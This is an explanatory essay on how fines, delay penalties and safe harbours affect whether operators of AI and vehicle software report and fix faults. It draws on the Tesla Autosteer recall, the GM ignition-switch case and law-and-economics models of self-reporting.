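# Whether penalties on AI operators can delay the recall, patching or shutdown of harmful systems

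## The difference between punishing an operator and stopping its system

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms people, public authorities need to remove the danger by having the system corrected or stopped, and to hold someone to account for what went wrong. Both efforts are usually directed at the same company, and often the same regulator is responsible for both. The two aims may conflict, because a company that fears punishment may be slower to admit that its system needs correcting.

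In a typical case, an engineer at a carmaker might find that the company's driver-assistance software sometimes fails to react to a parked fire engine. The company has to decide whom to tell and whether to send out corrected software, stop selling the feature until a correction exists, or switch it off in every car that has it. A regulator who hears of the fault can press for a quicker or more thorough fix, but may also fine the company for having sold the faulty version. If somebody has died, a prosecutor may take an interest too. The engineer's email about the fault is now evidence in any such case. Managers who expect all this might hurry the fix, or they might wish the engineer had not found the fault.

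A *remedial measure* removes or reduces a danger, such as a patch, a restriction, a withdrawal, a recall or a shutdown. A *punitive measure* imposes a penalty for past fault, such as a fine, a criminal conviction or imprisonment. The *operator* is whoever develops, supplies or runs the system and can change or stop it.

A single measure can both punish an operator and stop its system. A regulator who suspends a driverless-taxi company's licence takes dangerous cars off the street and also cuts off the company's income. What ends the measure is a rough guide to which purpose dominates. A suspension that ends when the company shows its cars are safe is mainly remedial, while one that runs for six months whatever the company repairs looks more like a punishment. This test doesn't settle every case. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous systems, describes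 the case of Everalbum, a photo app company that trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete the model as well as the underlying face data, which ended the misuse and also took away what the company had gained by it.

### Recalling, patching and shutting down software

When a physical product is withdrawn, shops stop selling it; when it is recalled, buyers return it. For software, *withdrawal* still means ending further supply, but a *recall* need not involve returning anything. It means taking back, disabling or correcting a system already in users' hands, which an operator may be able to do by sending an update. A *patch* is the corrected code itself, and a *shutdown* ends the system's operation.

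Tesla's recall of December 2023 left every affected car on the road. It covered all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autosteer, a feature that helps steer the car while the driver supervises. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the feature's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it, for instance by not paying attention. The remedy was an over-the-air update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver engaged the feature, and eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

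According to the report, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its investigation on August 13, 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. It upgraded the investigation in June 2022. Talks about a recall and possible software remedies began on October 16, 2023, and on December 5 Tesla agreed to a voluntary recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Two days later cars on the production line were getting the new software, and delivery to existing owners was due to begin on or shortly after December 12. The decision took nearly 28 months, and starting to carry it out took about a week. Some of the engineering must have happened during the talks, so a week understates the work, but most of the delay clearly came from investigating, disagreeing and negotiating.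 If punishment affects the timing of software fixes, the effect should appear in those stages.

The fix also reached most cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars as remedied by the first quarter of 2024, about 90% of the total, and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025.

A car counts as "remedied" here once it has the update, even if the danger remains. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall and opened a new one into whether the remedy worked. One reason was 20 crashes in cars that had already received the update, according to *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* (Bloomberg Tax, 2024). Without a rate for comparison, that count can't show whether the update reduced the crash rate. But part of the remedy, a more pronounced slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot had disengaged, did nothing until the driver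 switched it on. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor who studies automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis lay behind the claim that the changes would improve safety.

An operator can also patch a system without recalling it. In September 2021, about six weeks into the investigation, Tesla sent out an update to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark, but filed no recall notice. NHTSA (2021) wrote to ask why, citing the rule that a manufacturer must give notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) quotes the agency as writing that an update that mitigates such a defect also needs a notice. In American law, then, reporting makes a patch part of a recall. The notice also records that there was a defect and roughly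 when the company learned of it, which a regulator would need in order to penalise the company for being late.

A hosted model runs on the operator's own servers, and people use it through a website or an app. It is easier to correct than software in cars, because the operator changes it once for every user, whereas each car has to receive an update. The operator can switch it off just as easily. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist and antisemitic output.

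Published model weights are at the other extreme. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without its developer. The developer can take down the download page and publish a better version, but it can't disable existing copies or make anyone install the replacement. Court orders don't help much. Perez points out that weights can be copied quickly, that further training can make a derived model hard to recognise, and that existing deletion orders rely on the company's own sworn statement that it has complied. A problem can therefore be fully remedied only before the weights are published. After that, a threatened penalty could still make the developer warn people sooner, but it can't make a recall technically possible.

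Even where an operator can switch a system off, its effects may continue. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps using other software) can leave behind scheduled jobs and instructions it has already sent.

Perez used two language models to code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and resolved their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. Of 1,213 incidents, 241 involved stopping the system. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product, accounted for 76 of these, agencies or executive orders for 58, courts for 41, platforms and cloud providers for 34, and automatic technical cut-offs for 32. *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,060 incidents from a different catalogue, of which 15% led to any form of remedy and 4% to the end of a product or feature.

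The two studies define their categories differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Both also rely on public reports, so they will miss faults that companies fix quietly. This limitation matters because fear of punishment might well encourage quiet fixes. Still, Perez's figures suggest that operators' own choices, which penalties are supposed to influence, matter a good deal.

### Proportionality, interim orders and the enforcement pyramid

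*Proportionality* is the principle that a measure should be no heavier than its purpose requires. A remedial measure should be proportionate to the danger, and a punitive measure to the fault. A careful company may have to shut down a system that proves dangerous for reasons nobody could have foreseen, even though it deserves no fine. If a company was reckless, it may deserve a large fine even after making its system safe.

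American courts reach similar results through their review of agency decisions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second with the same effect, and an appeal court held that this was not contempt. The episode supports both sides of the argument about broad stops. The court reasonably objected to the lack of individual assessment, and the disruption was real, with deepwater permits falling by about 71%, according to one study that Perez cites. But an authority facing an unexplained disaster may not yet know which rigs are safe.

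*Interim orders* exist for that situation. An interim order binds at once, before anyone has proved fault or even established the cause. Perez's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months. China grounded it on March 11, 2019, the European regulator on March 12 and the US Federal Aviation Administration on March 13, a few days after the second crash. The American order let aircraft already in the air land, barred all other flights and set no date for the planes' return. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

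Regulators differ widely in whether they can issue interim stop orders themselves. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable. An interim order prevents an operator from keeping a system running merely by contesting blame. But it may impose heavy losses on an operator who turns out to have done nothing wrong, which is why proportionality matters most with these orders.

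The third idea concerns the order in which a regulator uses its powers. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed an *enforcement pyramid*, in which the regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and moves up only when the company fails to comply. In the book's example, the next steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or temporary suspension of a licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. If the company begins to comply, the regulator treats it more gently again. Braithwaite's later summary, also titled *Responsive regulation*, describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower steps until they fail, while letting everyone see that the regulator can escalate.

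The argument for measures short of closure is partly that a regulator can credibly threaten to use them. A regulator that can only close a business will rarely do so, because the public and politicians would think it excessive for most offences, and companies know this. Very harsh laws can therefore lead to weak enforcement. Intermediate measures can also discourage delay. A company that expects to bargain with its regulator gains by holding out, because it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. That gain can disappear if holding out brings larger penalties and more frequent inspections.

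In Braithwaite's fieldwork on nursing homes, inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders learned far more from staff than those who arrived as tough enforcers. Staff who cooperated also expected to escape punishment, which gave them a reason to talk that they would not have had with an agency that never punished anyone. These observations come from one kind of regulation. The survey of 96 Australian agencies in Ayres and Braithwaite's book found some that combined very large powers with a gentle manner, but they say their data could not show whether those agencies achieved more.

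The example pyramid fits dangerous AI systems poorly because it puts shutdown above prosecution, so a regulator who climbed it step by step would punish the operator first and stop the system last. That order may be tolerable for a nursing home with poor records, but it would have been inappropriate for the 737 MAX. Ayres and Braithwaite said explicitly that the steps would vary by field and that the pyramid's form mattered more than its content. A regulator could reasonably stop an urgent danger on the first day and still start at the bottom of the pyramid when choosing a punishment.

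### Three separate delays

Evidence could in principle settle whether the prospect of punishment made discovery, reporting or correction happen earlier or later than it otherwise would have.

It is hard to know whether an operator would have acted sooner without the threat of a penalty. Tesla's 28 months do not show that fear of a penalty caused delay, because the company disputed the regulator's analysis, and such a dispute takes time even when no fine is threatened. Better evidence would be internal documents that give people's reasons for waiting, or a difference in timing between similar operators who faced different penalties.

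Discovery, reporting and correction also need to be timed separately. Discovery time runs from when the fault exists until the operator knows of it. Reporting time runs from that knowledge until the authority is told, and correction time runs from the same knowledge until the danger is gone. These times can differ greatly. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could fail, as Quartz (2026) reported when NHTSA closed its investigation. Yet complaints had already fallen after software release 2023.38.4, according to The EV Report, so the correction seems to have reached many drivers well before the formal recall. Using a single date for both reporting and correction would either make the fix look slow or hide the late notice.

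## How a penalty can delay a fix, and how it can speed one

Suppose the carmaker's engineer has told the managers about the fault, but the regulator doesn't know about it. The managers can correct the software openly, which costs money and invites questions about why the faulty version went on sale, or they can keep quiet and hope nobody notices. A small model helps to illustrate which penalties push them towards each choice, though its numbers are imaginary and real managers care about more than fines.

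### When fixing a fault works as a confession

Fixing the fault costs the operator *c*. The fine for the *original fault*, meaning the breach or carelessness that made the system harmful, is *F*. A further *delay penalty*, *D*, applies if the operator knows of the danger and fails to report, correct or stop the system. The authority learns of the fault with probability *p* if the operator stays silent, and with probability *q* if the operator fixes it openly.

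Silence then costs *p*(*F* + *D*) on average. An open fix costs *c* + *qF*, because an operator who acts promptly owes no delay penalty. An operator who cares only about money will fix the fault promptly if the fix costs no more than silence, which after rearranging means:

*c* ≤ *pD* − (*q* − *p*)*F*

A larger delay penalty always makes this condition easier to meet. A larger fine for the original fault, *F*, makes it harder to meet whenever *q* is greater than *p*, because the operator is then more likely to pay the fine if it fixes the fault than if it hides it. If a fix leaves the chance of discovery unchanged, *F* has no effect on the decision. If a fix makes discovery less likely, perhaps because it prevents crashes that would have alerted the regulator, a larger *F* encourages an earlier fix. A larger *F* therefore delays a fix only when the fix makes discovery more likely, as with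 a formal recall notice, which is close to an admission of the fault.

An operator might face a $5 million fix, a $100 million fine and a further $50 million penalty for delay. The authority has a 30% chance of discovering a hidden fault and a 90% chance of discovering one that the operator fixes openly. Silence has an expected cost of 0.3 × $150 million = $45 million, while fixing has an expected cost of $5 million + 0.9 × $100 million = $95 million, so the operator stays silent. Even if the repair itself were free, fixing openly would cost $90 million, twice as much as silence.

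The model leaves out some strong reasons to act. Compensation claims accumulate as long as a fault keeps injuring people, and many managers would correct a lethal fault even if hiding it cost less. The incentive to hide is probably most dangerous where the harm is hard to trace to the system, because *p* is then low and few victims know whom to sue.

### Three ways to make silence more expensive than the fix

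A legislator could change the operator's choice by lowering the penalty for those who report and fix faults, raising it for those who delay, or making hidden faults easier to find.

| Rule | Cost of silence | Cost of fixing openly |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 95 |
| Fine of 39 for an operator who reports and fixes | 45 | 44 |
| Delay penalty of 250 instead of 50 | 105 | 95 |
| 80% chance of discovering a hidden fault, instead of 30% | 120 | 95 |

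The reduced fine is a *safe harbour*, a rule that removes or reduces a penalty for an operator that meets stated conditions. Here the operator must fix the fault promptly and *self-report*, which means telling the authority about the fault before the authority finds it. An operator that self-reports is certain to pay the fine, plus 5 for the fix, so self-reporting costs less than staying silent if the fine is below 40.

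With the other penalties unchanged, the delay penalty has to rise above about 217 to have the same effect. At 250, the operator has no reason to prefer silence even if an open fix will certainly bring the fine, because both choices cost 105. Alternatively, the chance of discovery has to rise above about 63%. Inspections, compulsory logs or rewards for whistleblowers might achieve this, at some public expense.

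Reducing the fine from 100 to 39 under the safe harbour barely changes what an operator expects to lose from a fault. With a 70% chance of escaping the normal fine, it expected to pay 30 in fines and 15 in delay penalties, or 45 in total. Under the safe harbour, a fault costs it 44. The operator therefore has almost as much financial reason as before to test its software carefully before release, and the public gets the fix.

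Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved the general result. In their basic model, people decide whether to do something harmful, know what they have done and are indifferent to risk. The authority examines a proportion *p* of them, at a cost each time, and makes no mistakes. An offender pays *s* if the authority catches them, or *r* if they confess, in which case the authority doesn't examine them. It pays to confess as long as *r* is no more than *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, the harmful act costs an offender the same as it did without confessions, so the same people commit it, but the authority saves the cost of examining everyone who confesses. (The limit in the example is 40 rather than 45 because the self-reporter also pays for the fix.)

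They found further advantages to self-reporting when they relaxed these assumptions. People who dislike risk are better off paying a smaller sum for certain than risking a large one. If examinations sometimes go wrong, the authority has to do more of them to deter people, so it saves more by not examining those who confess. But processing confessions costs money, and for numerous small offences this cost could outweigh the savings.

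Kaplow and Shavell barely considered repairs. They mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help to limit the damage, but their formal results concern the cost of enforcement. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, extended the theory to violations where cleaning up afterwards still brings benefits. Firms that report always do whatever clean-up is worthwhile, while firms that stay silent clean up only if the authority catches them. In the example, the authority fails to catch a silent operator 70% of the time, and the dangerous software then stays in use. Innes also found that the government can raise the penalty for non-reporters at no cost, which lets it achieve the same deterrence while spending less on enforcement.

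Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people often fail to report because they don't know they have broken a rule, underestimate the risk of punishment, or correctly judge that the authority is unlikely to catch them. They also thought that the discounts for reporting were often too small. For example, an operator with a 30% chance of being caught won't come forward for a 25% discount on the penalty.

### Operators who are already late

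A large delay penalty can discourage an operator that has missed the deadline from coming forward. Suppose the penalty of 250 falls due in full as soon as a reporting period ends, and the managers have spent that period arguing about whether the fault was a defect. The operator now owes 350 if the authority finds out, even if it has fixed the software by then. Coming forward costs 5 + 0.9 × 350 = 320, and silence costs 0.3 × 350 = 105. The delay penalty was a reason to fix the fault before the deadline, but afterwards it adds to the operator's reason to hide, just as the fine for the original fault does.

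A penalty that grows each day helps only if the amount still to be added is large compared with the amount already owed. Continuing to offer late reporters a reduced fine may work better. In this example, an operator that has missed the deadline would still report and fix the problem if its total fines were below 100.

The discount should still shrink as time passes and evidence accumulates. Kaplow and Shavell make this point about criminal confessions. A suspect needs a large reduction to confess when the police have little evidence, because silence would probably succeed, but only a small one once the case is nearly complete. An operator that expects its discount to shrink also has a reason to report early.

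### Companies that police themselves

The operator in the model has already found its fault, but companies also choose how hard to look for faults. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, studied this choice for crimes by employees. Under the traditional American rule, a company pays a fixed fine for each offence the authorities detect, however hard it tried to prevent them. Internal monitoring saves the company fines by deterring some employees, but it also produces records that prosecutors can demand, so they are more likely to learn of the offences that still occur. If the extra fines outweigh the savings, the company is better off not monitoring.

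Arlen and Kraakman (1997) illustrate the argument with an example in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. Without monitoring, five employees commit offences and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit offences, but the chance of detecting each rises to one in two. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Making the fine ten times larger doesn't make monitoring worthwhile, because the expected fines become ten times larger with or without it.

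Monitoring doesn't always increase the company's fines. If it cut the number of offences to two and raised the chance of detection only to one in three, the company would expect to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one. But it would still monitor too little. If the fine is set at three times the harm of an offence, to offset the one-in-three chance of detection, monitoring saves the company an amount equal to the harm of one offence, although it prevents three. A fine large enough to correct this would be too large for other purposes, leading companies to spend too much on prevention and produce too little.

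Fear of detection may deter employees from these offences, but it has no effect on software faults. Looking for faults is still useful because an operator can remove the ones it finds, though it has the same drawback of creating test reports and emails that can be used as evidence. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, but they argue that the basic structure of their solution also suits accidental harm where a company is liable regardless of fault.

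One proposed solution combines two kinds of liability. A company pays a moderate fine for any offence the authorities learn about, even if it did everything right, and a much higher one if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. The moderate fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection under good monitoring, so the company still has a reason to prevent offences and bears the full cost of its business. The higher fine makes monitoring and reporting worthwhile.

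The fines induce a company to report what it knows only if the higher fine, multiplied by the chance that the authorities find out, is at least as large as the moderate fine. If that chance is 80%, as in one of their examples, the higher fine must be at least a quarter larger than the moderate one. If it is 30%, the higher fine must be more than three times as large.

All this assumes that companies maximise profits and that courts can tell afterwards whether a company monitored properly. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that courts may get this wrong. They also warn that if only companies that have performed every duty get the lower fine, a company that expects to fail on one may give up on the rest. Where that is likely, they prefer separate discounts for monitoring and for reporting. An AI developer that had tested poorly would then still have a reason to report what it eventually found.

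A legislator might instead leave the fine unchanged and promise not to use a company's own findings against it, which would bring *q* closer to *p*. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that such a promise would lead companies to report, because to keep it the authorities would have to ignore what they had just learned and laboriously prove the case from outside evidence.

### Choosing not to know

The Coors Brewing Company reviewed the environmental effects of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. After the company disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to explain why companies hesitate to investigate themselves. They say the state would never have known about the emissions without Coors's review.

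In this model, a company doesn't know how much harm it causes, or how to stop it, until it pays for an investigation. Investigating also makes the authority more likely to learn about any harm that remains. Ordinary fines produce too little investigation for two reasons. First, the company may find problems that are too expensive to be worth fixing, and investigating makes it more likely to be fined for them. Second, when a problem is worth fixing, the company compares the cost of investigating and fixing it with the fine it could expect if it remained ignorant. That expected fine is less than the harm the fix would prevent.

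None of the three changes in the table solves this. Suppose an operator that never looks for the fault has a 20% chance of discovery, and owes no delay penalty because it didn't know about the fault. Its expected cost is 20, compared with 44 for an operator that knows about the fault under the safe harbour, and 95 under either of the other rules. On these numbers, an AI company would save money by not testing how its chatbot responds to suicidal users. Extending the delay penalty to operators that should have known, as American recall law does with its duty to give notice, helps a little. With the original delay penalty of 50, not looking would then cost 30, which is still less than 44.

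Pfaff and Sanchirico prefer a higher fine for operators who failed to look for faults. Under the safe harbour, a fine above 225 would make failing to look the most expensive choice. But regulators seldom know how hard a company has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on indirect signs. A regulator could impose a smaller fine when it finds the fault through the company's own documents, since companies that investigate are more likely to have them. It could also impose an extra fine for any problem so cheap to fix that the company would have fixed it had it known. They call this inverse negligence, and it reverses the usual practice of punishing a company more severely for what it knew.

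Disclosure can also be a sign of investigation, but they warn that a company might report a minor problem to distract the regulator from a serious one. The practical record is also uncertain. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) questions the US Environmental Protection Agency's claim that its policy of reduced fines has succeeded.

### How leniency can weaken care beforehand

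A regulator could make operators look for faults by cutting the self-reporter's fine much further. In the example, the fine would have to fall below 15 even if looking cost nothing. But a fine that low gives operators less reason to avoid faults. Suppose more careful testing before release costs 20 and would prevent a fault that is otherwise certain. With a self-reporter's fine of 39, a fault costs the operator 44, so the testing is worthwhile. With a fine of 10, a fault costs only 15, so it's cheaper to skip the testing, wait for problems and report them.

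In Stafford's model in *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, firms that report violations face gentler enforcement in future. This reward leads firms to check themselves more and to correct and disclose more of their accidental violations. It can also encourage them to avoid deliberate violations, but under reasonable conditions it can become a substitute for avoiding them. It is thus safest to keep the reduced penalty close to what an operator could expect if it stayed silent, and to exclude from leniency operators who knew of the danger before they released the system.

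### Managers who face prison

The people who decide for a company may face penalties of their own. Consider a manager who could go to prison for the original fault, and for longer if she concealed it. Suppose, as before, that the fault has a 30% chance of being discovered if she hides it and a 90% chance if she fixes it. She is better off hiding it unless the extra sentence for concealment is at least twice the sentence for the fault. If she risks two years for the fault, concealment has to add another four, assuming that each year in prison is equally bad. She doesn't pay for the fix, so making it cheaper doesn't change this result, and neither does a smaller fine for the company. A safe harbour that protects the company but leaves its managers open to prosecution may therefore fail, because the managers decide whether to use it.

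If the manager faces prison only for delay, the threat encourages a faster fix. Any risk of discovery gives her a reason to fix the fault, and the company pays for it. She may even fix too readily, for instance by withdrawing a useful system because of a trivial defect.

There are good arguments for aiming penalties at managers. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the burden of policing employees but don't directly pay the company's fines. They cite a 1989 California law as an example of statutes that make managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations. Buell (2017) argues in *Criminally Bad Management* that civil liability and pay arrangements have only limited effects on managers' behaviour, which helps to explain why people turn to the criminal law.

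Kaplow and Shavell see a particular advantage in threatening non-reporters with prison. In their basic model everyone who commits the offence confesses, so the threat deters without anyone going to prison. In practice some people will misjudge the risk and stay silent, and the state will have to decide whether to imprison them.

The engineer who found the fault may want to report it even if the managers don't. Angelucci and Han, who study companies and employees facing separate penalties, note that leniency schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, but that schemes for employees who come forward are rare. Offering leniency to those employees would raise *p*, because managers could no longer count on everyone keeping quiet.

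### Fines the company cannot pay

A small operator with assets of 60 can't pay a fine of 100, let alone a delay penalty, so it can lose at most 60. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of 18 (0.3 × 60). Openness has an expected cost of 54.5, because the operator spends 5 on the fix and then has a 90% chance of losing the remaining 55. Raising the delay penalty to 250 makes no difference to this operator, and raising the chance of discovery to 80% isn't enough either, because silence would still cost only 48. A reduced fine for openness would make openness cheaper than silence, but only if the fine is below 13.

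Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes in the United States between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Among other things, they suggest inspecting companies' monitoring before anything goes wrong and penalising shortcomings then, separately from any later offence. A small company might be able to pay such a penalty, and would have a reason to avoid it. In AI, this matters most for start-ups and for developers with few assets whose software many people use.

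### Patching a hosted model without telling anyone

The operator of a hosted model can also correct the model and say nothing. Suppose a quiet patch leaves the chance of discovery at 30%, and the operator owes no delay penalty if it patches promptly. The patch then costs 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35. Leaving the fault alone costs 45 and an open fix costs 95, so the operator corrects the fault and keeps it secret.

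If the fine for the original fault rises from 100 to 1,000, the quiet patch costs 305, leaving the fault alone costs 315 and the open fix costs 905. A quiet patch still saves the operator 10, so its reason to patch is as strong as before, but the extra cost of fixing the fault openly has risen from 60 to 600. When *q* for a quiet patch is close to *p*, heavy penalties for the original fault therefore discourage reporting much more than patching. A quiet patch leaves the public safer than no patch, but other operators with the same fault don't hear about it, people already harmed may never learn the cause, and no regulator can check whether the patch works.

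In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a company that completely fixes a problem owes nothing, whether or not it discloses the problem. That is reasonable when a company stops pollution before the pollution does damage. It fits less well when a chatbot has already injured someone, because a patch doesn't undo the injury and the operator may still owe a fine for it.

The option of patching quietly also lowers the fine that a safe harbour can impose and still encourage reporting. A fine of 39 made reporting cheaper than leaving the fault alone, but an operator who can patch quietly for 35 will report only if the fine is below 30. A penalty for failing to report could make quiet patching more expensive than reporting. But if the full delay penalty of 50 applies to everyone who fails to report, the quiet patch costs 50 and leaving the fault alone costs 45, so an operator determined to stay silent would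 save money by not patching. The penalty for failing to report should therefore be lower for an operator who has removed the danger than for one who has left it in place.

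## General Motors' ignition switches and the penalties in United States recall law

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled its Chevrolet Cobalt for a faulty ignition switch that one of its engineers had quietly corrected in new cars almost eight years earlier. The switch turned too easily, so a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags.

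The case is useful because two investigations recorded what people inside the company knew and why they waited. In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a Jenner & Block lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) described interviewing more than 230 witnesses and collecting over 41 million documents. In September 2015 GM admitted the truth of a long statement of facts, which prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

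### Thirteen years from test to recall

Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch turned with less force than GM's specification required. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway, because fixing the switch might have delayed production or harmed its electrical performance. GM began selling the Saturn Ion with this switch in 2002 and the Cobalt in 2004, and customers soon complained that their engines were cutting out. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch off the engine.

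GM's engineers treated this as an inconvenience. Those who studied the complaints didn't realise that the airbags lost power along with the engine, although some other employees had understood the connection by 2001. The engineers decided that safety wasn't at stake, so they weighed each fix against its cost and rejected them all, including a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Instead, GM sent dealers a bulletin offering a plastic key insert to customers who complained, and only about 430 customers received one.

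In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one for new cars but kept the same part number. The change was like an unannounced software patch. Cars already on the road kept the old switch, and GM's investigators spent years wondering why the airbag failures seemed to stop with later models. In 2012 the engineer told an investigator who asked that nothing relevant had changed.

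People outside GM were the first to link the ignition switch to the airbag failures. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer, reporting on a crash that had killed two teenagers, suggested that the switch's position had stopped the airbags from deploying. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion that April. GM's engineers reached it in spring 2012, after measuring switches at a salvage yard with fish scales from a tackle shop. More careful tests on May 22 confirmed that the switches were weak.

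On January 31, 2014, GM decided to issue a recall, and it told NHTSA a week later. The first recall covered about 700,000 vehicles, and by the end of March the total exceeded two million. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths, one of them after its staff had identified the cause. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims, the same number of deaths that Reuters linked to the switch, according to Just Auto.

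### Liability, ignorance or organisation

Until about 2011, the delay seems to have come mostly from ignorance, made worse by bad organisation. The problem passed through a series of committees that rarely kept minutes, and no single person was responsible for solving it. Valukas told the U.S. House of Representatives that he had found nobody who deliberately withheld information they considered relevant to safety.

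GM's own practices encouraged some of this ignorance, though. The manager who controlled the wording of the 2005 dealer bulletin had the word "stall" removed to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, so a dealer searching for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. Employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, although he found no lawyer who had told them this. In 2008 GM trained staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect" and, as a warning, showed them a memo that a plaintiff's lawyer had used against another carmaker. This is the effect Arlen predicted, in which a company avoids creating records that others could use against it. It can't explain the original misjudgement, since the training came three years after the engineers had rejected the fixes, but it probably made the mistake harder to discover.

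Lawsuits also helped to expose the fault. In July 2011, GM lawyers handling airbag claims called a meeting with the company's safety investigators because they thought the problem was getting too little attention. In April 2013, a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia confronted the switch's engineer with X-ray photographs showing that the part had changed. Without claims for damages, the recall might well have come even later.

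The same lawsuit then delayed GM's own investigation. GM hired an outside expert to explain the difference between the switches, and the company's investigator understood that he should pause his work until the expert had finished. In July the expert confirmed what the family's side had already shown. GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury could find that the company had done essentially nothing for nine years. GM settled the case for $5 million in August but didn't begin its formal recall process until November. Richard Zitrin, a legal ethics scholar quoted by Business Standard, inferred from this pattern of settlements that GM's lawyers had helped keep the fault secret "case by case". Valukas found no evidence that GM had settled any case to prevent a recall.

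Ignorance can't explain the last 20 months of the delay. By then, GM's staff were looking for an affordable remedy that would appeal to customers, enough parts to carry it out, and a complete explanation for NHTSA. In December 2013 the director responsible for the recall process wrote that the last thing GM needed was to "rush a decision" and have it appear on NHTSA's website before the company could repair the cars. Others worried about how the "timeline" would look to the regulator. An operator that is already late faces this problem, but GM decided on the recall within weeks, and the admitted facts don't show that worry about the timeline delayed it.

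None of these reasons justified failing to warn owners. When GM announced the recall, it told owners to remove everything but the ignition key from their key rings while they waited for parts, which it expected to have from April 7. It could have issued that warning in 2012 at almost no cost. It had given similar advice in 2005, while assuring a newspaper that the problem wasn't a safety issue.

Both accounts come from people with something at stake. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called Valukas's report a corporate defence against criminal charges and complained that it left out evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. Valukas and his firm later represented GM in its agreement with prosecutors, and GM admitted the prosecutors' facts to avoid a trial. But the accounts largely agree on the dates, and both suggest that fear of liability mattered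 mainly because it discouraged people from writing things down. Neither contains much evidence that anyone at GM feared a government fine.

### A five-day deadline that starts with a decision

A carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after it has both learned of a defect and decided in good faith that the defect relates to safety. It must then tell the owners and repair the cars free of charge. In the notice that widened the ignition switch recall, General Motors (2014) wrote that it "has decided that a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". These duties also cover the software of driverless cars.

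If a deadline starts only once a company makes a decision, the company has a reason not to make it. At GM only a committee of three vice-presidents could declare a safety defect, and staff kept the switch out of the process that led to that committee. In November 2013 GM showed NHTSA figures suggesting that it took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a problem had entered the formal process. The switch had entered that process two days earlier, after about 804 days of investigation, and the decision took another 87 days. Counting from the start of the formal process leaves out the earlier investigation, so it can make even a very late recall look fairly prompt.

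The courts have partly closed this gap. In an earlier case against GM, a federal court said in 1987 that a manufacturer can't escape its duties simply by declining to reach a conclusion. But NHTSA still has to show when the company knew enough, and in the ignition switch case the agency didn't know there was anything to investigate.

The law fines a carmaker only for delay, not for selling a car with a defect it didn't know about. For the original fault, the company pays for repairs, compensation and sometimes punitive damages. In terms of the earlier model, GM faced a large *F*, mostly from private claims, and a small *D*.

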